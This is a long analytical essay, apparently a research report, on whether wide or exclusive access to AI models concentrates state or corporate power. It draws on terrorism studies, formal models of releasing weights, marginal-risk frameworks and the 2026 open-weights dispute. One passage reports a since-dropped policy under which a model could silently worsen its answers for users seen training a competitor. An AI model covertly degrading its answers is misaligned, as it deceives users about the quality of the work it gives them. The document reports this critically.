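Samuel Hammond made a related argument about AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series. He imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to living without privacy, wear lead underwear and rebuild their walls, or ban the glasses and create a powerful authority to inspect everyone's eyewear. A voluntary agreement not to use the glasses would collapse, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Hammond considers this barely a metaphor, since AI can already detect people's positions from disturbances in a room's wifi signals.

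Hammond argues that a small minority can determine how everyone else has to live. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. Nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and every air passenger has faced stricter security since. If AI creates risks everywhere, Hammond expects shops and parks to be run more like airports. He warns that releasing models faster than defences can adapt could bring about the "AI Leviathan" that supporters of open source fear most. But he also calls open models an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies.

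Hammond thinks a government may also clamp down without an attack, because AI threatens its authority. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, he gives the example of China, whose 2023 draft rules required chatbot providers to verify users and pass security reviews, and banned content that subverted state power. He also cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. States may therefore expand whenever monitoring becomes easier, even without an attack.

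In liberal democracies, however, Hammond expects that the state would probably grow weaker relative to society, because constitutional limits would push much of the surveillance into private companies and companies would adopt AI faster than governments. He borrows the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty needs a balance between the power of the state and that of society. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, later named the two ways of losing that balance a "despotic Leviathan", where the state is too strong, and an "absent Leviathan", where it is too weak. Wide access could lead to either, so the claim that the state would gain more than everyone else does not hold for every country.

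The third Foundation for American Innovation essay compares AI with the printing press, which Hammond thinks led to civil wars and eventually to centralised nation-states. By his own account, the English Civil War had many causes and began about two centuries after the invention of printing. The comparison offers a possible sequence of events but little evidence that AI would follow it.

### Do attacks lead to lasting state power?

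Terrorism is a more direct test of how governments respond when small groups do great harm. Hunter (2016), in *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights*, studied 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007 and found that attacks weakened civil liberties and political rights, more so in some types of democracy than in others. Countries that suffer attacks may already have been changing, so Adam and Tsavou (2024), in *Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties*, allowed for conditions before each attack. Using data for 1972 to 2018, they too found that democracies restricted civil liberties after international attacks, which they describe as an extended state of emergency.

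Formal emergencies are one way this happens. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and that government repression generally rose substantially once one was in force. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, perhaps because they expected voters to disapprove. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks, perhaps because repression provokes further violence or because governments declare emergencies where the threat is greatest.

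Legal protections appear to offer limited help. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?*, found that neither explicit protection of the press nor guarantees of independent courts reduced the loss of press freedom after terrorist attacks. How much emergency power a constitution grants may matter more. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, found that governments in Muslim-majority countries were more likely to increase repression after terrorism if the constitution gave them more discretion. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, concluded that the attacks themselves, not legislation or constitutional limits, drove government responses.

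Other studies find a narrower reaction. James Piazza and James Igoe Walsh, whose work PoliSciData summarises, found that governments responded to transnational attacks with more killings and disappearances, but did not consistently restrict freedoms such as speech and assembly. Coercion can therefore grow while public liberties look intact. *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (Bolleyer 2019) found that legal restrictions generally grew in five Western countries, but to very different degrees. The chapter *Democratic Danger for Democracy?* rejects the common assumption that almost all Western democracies restricted civil liberties after 2001.

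The evidence that new powers last is strongest for laws. Nearly all the G20 countries passed anti-terrorism laws after the 2001 attacks, and the political scientist Braml found the vast majority of them still in force 20 years later. The public fear that helps pass such laws fades much sooner. *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard, 2023) found that heightened fear in the United Kingdom lasted up to 120 days after deadly attacks and only about a month after smaller ones. However, a law may stay in force with little use, and governments might have expanded surveillance anyway as it became cheaper.

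A serious AI-assisted attack would probably bring new state powers, and some of them would probably stay. It is much less certain how far those powers would shift the balance of force towards the state, because these studies measure rights and repression rather than the balance of force. The attacks they cover were also far smaller than the disasters Bostrom considers, which could provoke a much harsher response. Restricting access to a model would not rule out a backlash, because a government might react just as strongly to an attack by someone who had stolen the model.

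### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to avoid both dangers in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He distrusts both unrestrained AI development and any small group that would control AI on everyone's behalf. He wants inventors to focus on technology that helps people protect themselves, an approach he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration. Examples include clean indoor air and fast vaccine development, which protect against engineered diseases, and software proven to lack certain flaws. If such protection were widespread, an attacker with a capable model could do less harm, and a government would have less reason to watch everyone.

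Bostrom had earlier proposed a similar principle, differential technological development: delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology eventually arrives, a society is safer if the vaccine comes before the virus. Forethought's plan to give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems applies the same idea, and Hammond also puts his hope in defensive AI.

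Favouring defence is hard when the same ability serves both sides. Programmers and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a model released for defence may help whoever acts first. Defences can also be slow to deploy. A city may need years to fit air filters in its schools and stations, while an attacker needs to find only one building without them. Bostrom adds that destruction may always be easier than protection in some areas, possibly including nuclear weapons. If so, favouring defence would delay the danger in those areas without removing it.

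Technology that defends a country may also strengthen its government against its own people. Bostrom counts better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes as protective, but a government could use some of the same tools to find secret meetings. Castles likewise helped nobles far more than peasants. Buterin's approach depends on who owns the defences as well as how well they work, which is why he prefers tools that people can use without a central authority.

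Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover all of these chips, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines while leaving another's running. This design limits favouritism, but a few institutions would still have the power to shut down everyone's chips.

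### When each theory would hold

Exclusive access to powerful AI would concentrate force if AI could replace enough of the people a ruler needs, if those systems obeyed the ruler, and if nobody else had comparable AI. The danger would be much smaller if people who could refuse an order still controlled most weapons, or if several independent institutions could inspect the ruler's systems and match their capabilities.

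Wide access would concentrate force if the harm small groups could do grew faster than defences, governments responded with controls on the whole population, and no court, election or rival later removed those controls. Good defences would make such controls less likely. A weak state might fail to impose them, which would leave people exposed to attackers but would not concentrate force in the state.

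Both theories can be true at once because they may apply to different abilities. Public access to a model that gives excellent political advice could reduce a president's advantage over the opposition, while public access to one that designs dangerous viruses could lead to mass surveillance. A country could also face both dangers in turn. After an attack with a widely available model, its government might restrict access, merge the private AI projects and monitor the population. A later leader could then use the government's exclusive AI and surveillance system to take complete control. The attack could even be staged, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where a head of state carries out a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers.

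Exclusive access can provoke other states as well. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that if the United States seemed about to gain AI that could overpower its rivals, a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, even if such an advantage was never technically possible. An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work if the rival is unsure whether the United States would gain such an advantage or want to use it.

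Citizens would face the same problem of trust if their government took exclusive control of AI after an attack and promised to give it up later. This is a harder version of Feaver's dilemma, because the government would no longer need soldiers who might make it keep its promise.

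## Formal models of releasing or withholding a model

Formal models make explicit some important quantities that the two theories of how AI could concentrate force leave vague, such as how much a release adds to each side's capacity and how soon each side would have caught up without it. Even a simple calculation shows that the strongest actor's share of capacity and the harm weak actors can do may move in different directions.

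### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Let an actor's capacity be the quality of its model multiplied by its compute. A state has 1,000 units of compute and a model of quality 10, so its capacity is 10,000. A hundred private groups each have one unit of compute and a model of quality 2, so their combined capacity is 200. A developer then publishes the weights of a model of quality 9, and every group downloads them.

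The state's share of total capacity falls from 98 to 92 per cent. The drop is small because the state still has ten times as much compute as all the groups together. But if serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, takes a capacity of 5, the release raises the number of groups that can cause it from none to all 100.

Now suppose the state also starts with a model of quality 2 and downloads the new one. Its share does not change, but its lead over the groups grows from 1,800 units to 8,100.

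| Case | State's share | State's lead over all groups | Groups able to do serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State has the better model, before release | 98% | 9,800 | 0 |
| The same state, after release | 92% | 9,100 | 100 |
| State has the same model as the groups, before release | 91% | 1,800 | 0 |
| The same state, after release | 91% | 8,100 | 100 |

A state may also need a minimum capacity for some tasks. If monitoring every citizen takes a capacity of 5,000, the second state can do it only after the release, even though its share of capacity has not changed.

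The example assumes that extra compute always helps. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that some fields may have a performance ceiling, near which the leader has little or no advantage. Safety then depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence. Even without a ceiling, a better model may not help the defender enough. For example, a defender with an excellent protein predictor may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

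The example also assumes that the groups would have kept their old model forever if the developer had withheld the new one. In practice, both the groups and the state might have found substitutes.

### Who a restriction delays

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The factors they identified included whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could absorb it and deploy a fix. Commey (2026) models these two factors mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

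In the model, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI system that three kinds of outsiders might use. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for substitutes by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers or using a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, and their number grows when access is easy. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who could use the system for protection.

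The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** it keeps the model on its own servers or admits only approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** it gives selected defenders the model early and publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights at once with default protections, which a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them at once with few protections.

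Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey uses exponential waiting times, so an actor's chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. An actor with rate *λ* waits 1/*λ* years on average. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

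The first proposition gives the expected time that an actor has the capability under restriction, counting later years for less. With a discount rate *ρ*, this time is

*λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)].

At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, having the capability permanently from today is worth 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. Restriction delays both groups but delays defenders more, as it does whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

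The second proposition concerns a particular date, *t* years from now. If the model supplies useful capability *q*, immediate release raises an actor's expected capability on that date by

*q* × e^(−*λt*).

The second factor is the chance that the actor would still have no substitute. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the results after one year are:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
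|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to zero | Nearly 1 |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps the adversaries who most worry governments, but it helps opportunists most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each can do.

Other assumptions reverse the order of the first two groups. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but they still gain slightly more from release because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

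The assumption that actors find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If a rival developer publishes a comparable model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. Their waits would then differ by less than the rates imply, although one group might still put the model to use faster.

### When release overtakes control

Commey compares policies by their welfare, which is the benefits of a policy minus the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for lasting losses. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. In the baseline, the penalty is positive for open weights because nobody can recall the copies.

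In a simplified version, each additional unit of adversary capability does the same amount of harm. Under open release, sophisticated adversaries have the model from the first day, so it makes no difference how fast they could have found a substitute. Under control, the harm grows as they find substitutes faster. If control is better when they never find one and worse when they find one immediately, the two policies tie at exactly one rate:

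threshold rate = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*).

The numerator of *θ* is the amount by which control would beat release if sophisticated adversaries never found a substitute, and the denominator is the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. For example, a *θ* of 0.6 gives a threshold of about 0.53 a year, so release is better if adversaries' average wait for a substitute would be shorter than 1.9 years. With a *θ* of 0.8, the wait would have to be shorter than about nine months.

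There may be no threshold at which the better choice changes. If opportunists would do enough damage, control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If open access brings large enough benefits, release is better even when substitutes are slow to appear. In the special case where an adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model takes nothing away from it. Control is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

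Removable safeguards can still be worthwhile in this formal model. A sophisticated adversary removes them, but in the baseline they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse while reducing the AI model's defensive value by 13 per cent. They are not worthwhile if they obstruct useful work more than they prevent harm.

### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability that they succeed is

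[*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*)] × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)],

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, an average of about five months, a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, it succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Extending the window barely helps, because adversaries usually find a substitute first.

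*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a more favourable view of early access. It treats release as a game in which the laboratory first decides how long to keep a new AI model from attackers. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch each software flaw, each attempting one step a week. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit or work backwards from a published patch. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install everywhere.

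Each side's chance of completing a step depends on its AI model. Landolt and colleagues could not measure those chances, so they asked a panel of five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, to estimate them from benchmark results. If both sides have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit and a defender about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, preparing the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks and the defender usually ships first.

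In the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly changed the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone lowered the frequency to 0.26 and cut the losses by 28 per cent. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates within their range of uncertainty, a period of early access remained the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

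They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. But under the panel's estimates for GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after about 39, so the advantage also depends on the estimates for newer models. The game also assumes that attackers cannot obtain a substitute during the window, but in Commey's model that possibility matters most. Both models let the laboratory decide who counts as a defender, which gives it a form of power over everyone left out.

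### How much the ranking depends on the assumptions

With Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the highest welfare. Safeguarded open weights rank a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. This window length is not a recommendation, since it is near the two-year maximum that Commey imposed.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including substitution rates, opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. Two further scans used narrower and wider ranges for the same inputs. In the main scan, safeguarded open weights came first most often:

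| Policy | Share of combinations in which it ranked first |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won 7.7 per cent of the time with the narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

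The scans are more useful for showing which inputs matter. In the main scan, controlled access came out best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter for adversary substitution to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. The assumed benefits of openness mattered more than substitution speed. As they rose, the share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent. Two analysts who agree about every security risk could therefore still rank the policies differently because they value privacy or competition differently.

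A laboratory may rank the options differently again. Controlled access brings it subscriptions and dependent customers, even if the restriction gives defenders no head start. Open release can also be too attractive to a company if it undercuts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### A security service and the citizens it watches

Commey's model ranks policies by their net benefit to society, not by how much they concentrate coercive capacity, so the top-ranked policy could leave one actor with almost all of it. Surveillance by the provider and political capture of the controlled system enter only as unmeasured parts of broader cost and benefit terms. The model also has no separate term for a government taking on new powers in response to attacks.

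The first two propositions, however, do not depend on the welfare ranking and can describe any two groups. For example, a security service could replace the sophisticated adversaries, and the citizens it watches could replace the defenders. With the baseline rates, release would add more to the citizens' capability after one year than to the service's only if the model is at least 0.78 times as useful to the citizens as to the service. That figure is e^(−0.25), where 0.25 is the difference between the two rates.

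The condition may be hard to meet because a security service has data centres, trained staff and records on the population, so the same model may be far more useful to it than to citizens. If the model is only half as useful to citizens, release adds 0.25 to their capability and 0.39 to the service's. Citizens would gain more only over periods longer than about 2.8 years, and both gains are small by then because most actors would have found a substitute anyway.

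The result also depends on what the service could get without the release. Applying Commey's formula to four situations gives these gains after one year:

| Situation if the developer withholds the weights | Added to the service by release | Added to citizens by release |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, model equally useful to both | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Baseline rates, model half as useful to citizens | 0.39 | 0.25 |
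| Service already has the restricted model | 0 | 0.50 |
| Service finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and citizens at 1.5, model equally useful to both | 0.82 | 0.22 |

The third situation is the exclusive access that Forethought fears, and release then helps only the citizens. The fourth could arise when foreign suppliers refuse to serve a repressive government but its citizens can still subscribe to hosted models abroad. Release then mainly helps the service, which no longer needs the suppliers' consent. Releasing a model can therefore reduce one state's advantage over its citizens and increase another's.

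The welfare calculation would also need to change. Commey counts adversaries' capability as harmful and defenders' as protective, but a security service may use the same AI model to find a bomb-maker or a dissident. An analyst would have to decide how much of the service's work counts as protection before using the formal model to rank the policies.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Wide access may also change the balance between attackers and defenders by making everyone more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that as both sides invest more, the increase can help attackers at first and defenders later.

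Their software model has a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds a random selection, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average. If each side finds 50, the average rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none.

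An invasion can follow the same pattern. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each with room for 1,000 soldiers a side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender spreads its soldiers evenly and the attacker sends all of its own to one place, where 800 get through. With 2,000 a side, 1,200 get through. With 5,000 a side, none do, because the defender can station 500 soldiers at each place, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers that fit there.

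The advantage shifts back to the defender only if the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible with missile defence, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in one another's way and might destroy each other. Without full coverage, more missiles get through as both sides fire more, since each interceptor may miss. If half the interceptors hit, five missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 50 get through when each side fires 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might eventually cover the space around a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

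For software, better tools could therefore be dangerous at first and protective later. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. If attackers and defenders use the same open model, their discoveries may overlap more, which would favour wide access. But Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers add them constantly. Defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

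Defenders also have to use the tools. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that many organisations do not invest enough for the scaling argument to apply. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. Such businesses have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so this protection may disappear before the businesses change their habits. Large technology companies could meanwhile reach the point where more investment favours defence, and smaller organisations might come to depend on them for protection.

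### Risk compared with what already exists

Commey's formulas and the worked example compare the world after a release with the world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to misuse. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk that an open model creates beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. For example, an open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds little risk.

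Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether open models add to the risk of misuse. Researchers should describe the threat and the likely attackers, then establish the existing risk and the existing defences. They should then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed this analysis. The six might still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

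The risk added by releasing a model openly can differ greatly between uses. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, partly because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. In making this judgement, they considered the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They found a considerable added risk from non-consensual sexual images, since people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and easily bypass safeguards.

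OpenAI used this kind of comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave more weight to the difference than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the added risk of open weights over closed ones remains unclear.

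The choice of baseline can greatly affect how risky a release appears. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each developer compares its model with the riskiest one already available, every release may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Ten successive releases that each raised the risk by 5 per cent, for example, would together raise it by 63 per cent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of at least six AI companies allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival's seem weaker, even though it has only partial information about them.

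Marginal risk alone is also not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework does not weigh the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of withholding a model, and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. They count spreading control over what models may do among more people as one benefit of open weights, but doubt that open weights would reduce concentration in the market for computing hardware. Their framework assesses misuse, so a study of concentration would instead need to assess how much a release adds to what a police force, a company or an opposition party could already do.

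### The quantities nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that remain unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to obtain one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
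5. How much extra protection comes from having many independent defenders, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into attack or defence.
6. How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how quickly defenders can get an exception, and whether they can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Published figures on how far open models lag behind closed ones do not give the first two, because an adversary may steal a model before a comparable one is released, and a small hospital may be unable to run a model that has been public for a year. Reports of attacks do not give the fourth, because they rarely show what the attacker could have done without the model.

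A formal model of the concentration of coercive power would also need to specify how much compute a ruler and the people who might resist can each use, how useful the same AI is to each side, and how much capability either side needs before it can compel the other. The threshold of 5,000 units for monitoring a population was invented for the worked example, and nobody knows the real one.

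## Who can run a downloadable model, and how well

Whether releasing a model spreads power depends partly on who has the compute to run it, and AI companies argued about this publicly in the summer of 2026. On 17 July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in the world, and promised to publish its weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A week later a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), arguing that open weights strengthen competition, which keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories.

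Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban, and agreed that open weights expand access and give customers more control. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build a stronger model than any American one. He thought it would not matter whether that government published the weights, because it might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army and the security ministry.

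In August, Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker would not bet on that himself, and an Anthropic researcher called the story false (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*). Amodei replied on 15 August in a long social media post, summarised in Fortune (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations, because models keep improving as developers spend more on them. He thought open weights help to some extent but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant the leading laboratories and perhaps the hardware companies. He had more faith in fair institutions to disperse power.

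Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, had argued against centralised access at the start of July in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He warned that a handful of private companies were coming to decide who could work on the most advanced AI. He gave the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thought the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make. He thought openness alone was not enough, and called for a public research effort with its own large supply of compute. The letter's signatories likewise asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute. Both sides therefore accept that weights are of limited use without chips, but they disagree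 about how much people can do with the weights alone.

Almost everyone involved had money at stake. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, credits Nvidia. Nvidia sells AI chips and Microsoft rents out computers that contain them, so both can earn more when customers get a good model free. Amazon, AMD, Intel and the cloud company CoreWeave also signed, as did Baker's fund and SpaceX, in which he was an early investor. So did Databricks and Perplexity, which Konwinski co-founded. Anthropic sells access to closed models, had released no open-weight ones and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If Amodei is right about who would gain power, some of the letter's largest signatories would be among them.

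### Months behind the best closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. It measures how many days each open model lags behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

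This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, so there is no steady trend across these releases. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found an average lag of around three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

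How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident. The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

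Cyberattack matters more for coercive power, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how capable open models are at it in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

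*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, although the two organisations used different tests. Part of a cyber lag can also be deliberate. For example, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

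A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model passed a certain level, but not how much better the best closed model is now. AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind on the short tasks and still far below those two models.

Raschka compared only models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory used a model internally for three months before selling access, its staff would be about six months ahead of people who rely on Kimi K3.1 Pro, rather than three. Selected partners can have a similar lead. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found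 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similarly strong abilities available to everyone about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their estimate is close to the independent ones.

This private lead matters most in a company's relationship with its government. Officials who can use only public models may be unable to check what a laboratory's newest system can do, and downloading an open model does not solve that problem.

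### The price of running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. It consists largely of 896 specialised sub-networks. For each token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes, it uses 16 of these plus some shared ones, about 104 billion weights in total. The choice of sub-networks changes with every token, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. According to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), just holding the weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Even then the model might be too slow to use, because the connections between the machines are far slower than those in a data centre.

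Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) gives Chinese prices for this and two other open models, converted here at seven yuan to the dollar:

| Model | Chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 Nvidia H200s | $270,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 Nvidia H200s | $540,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 Nvidia B200s | $3.7 million |

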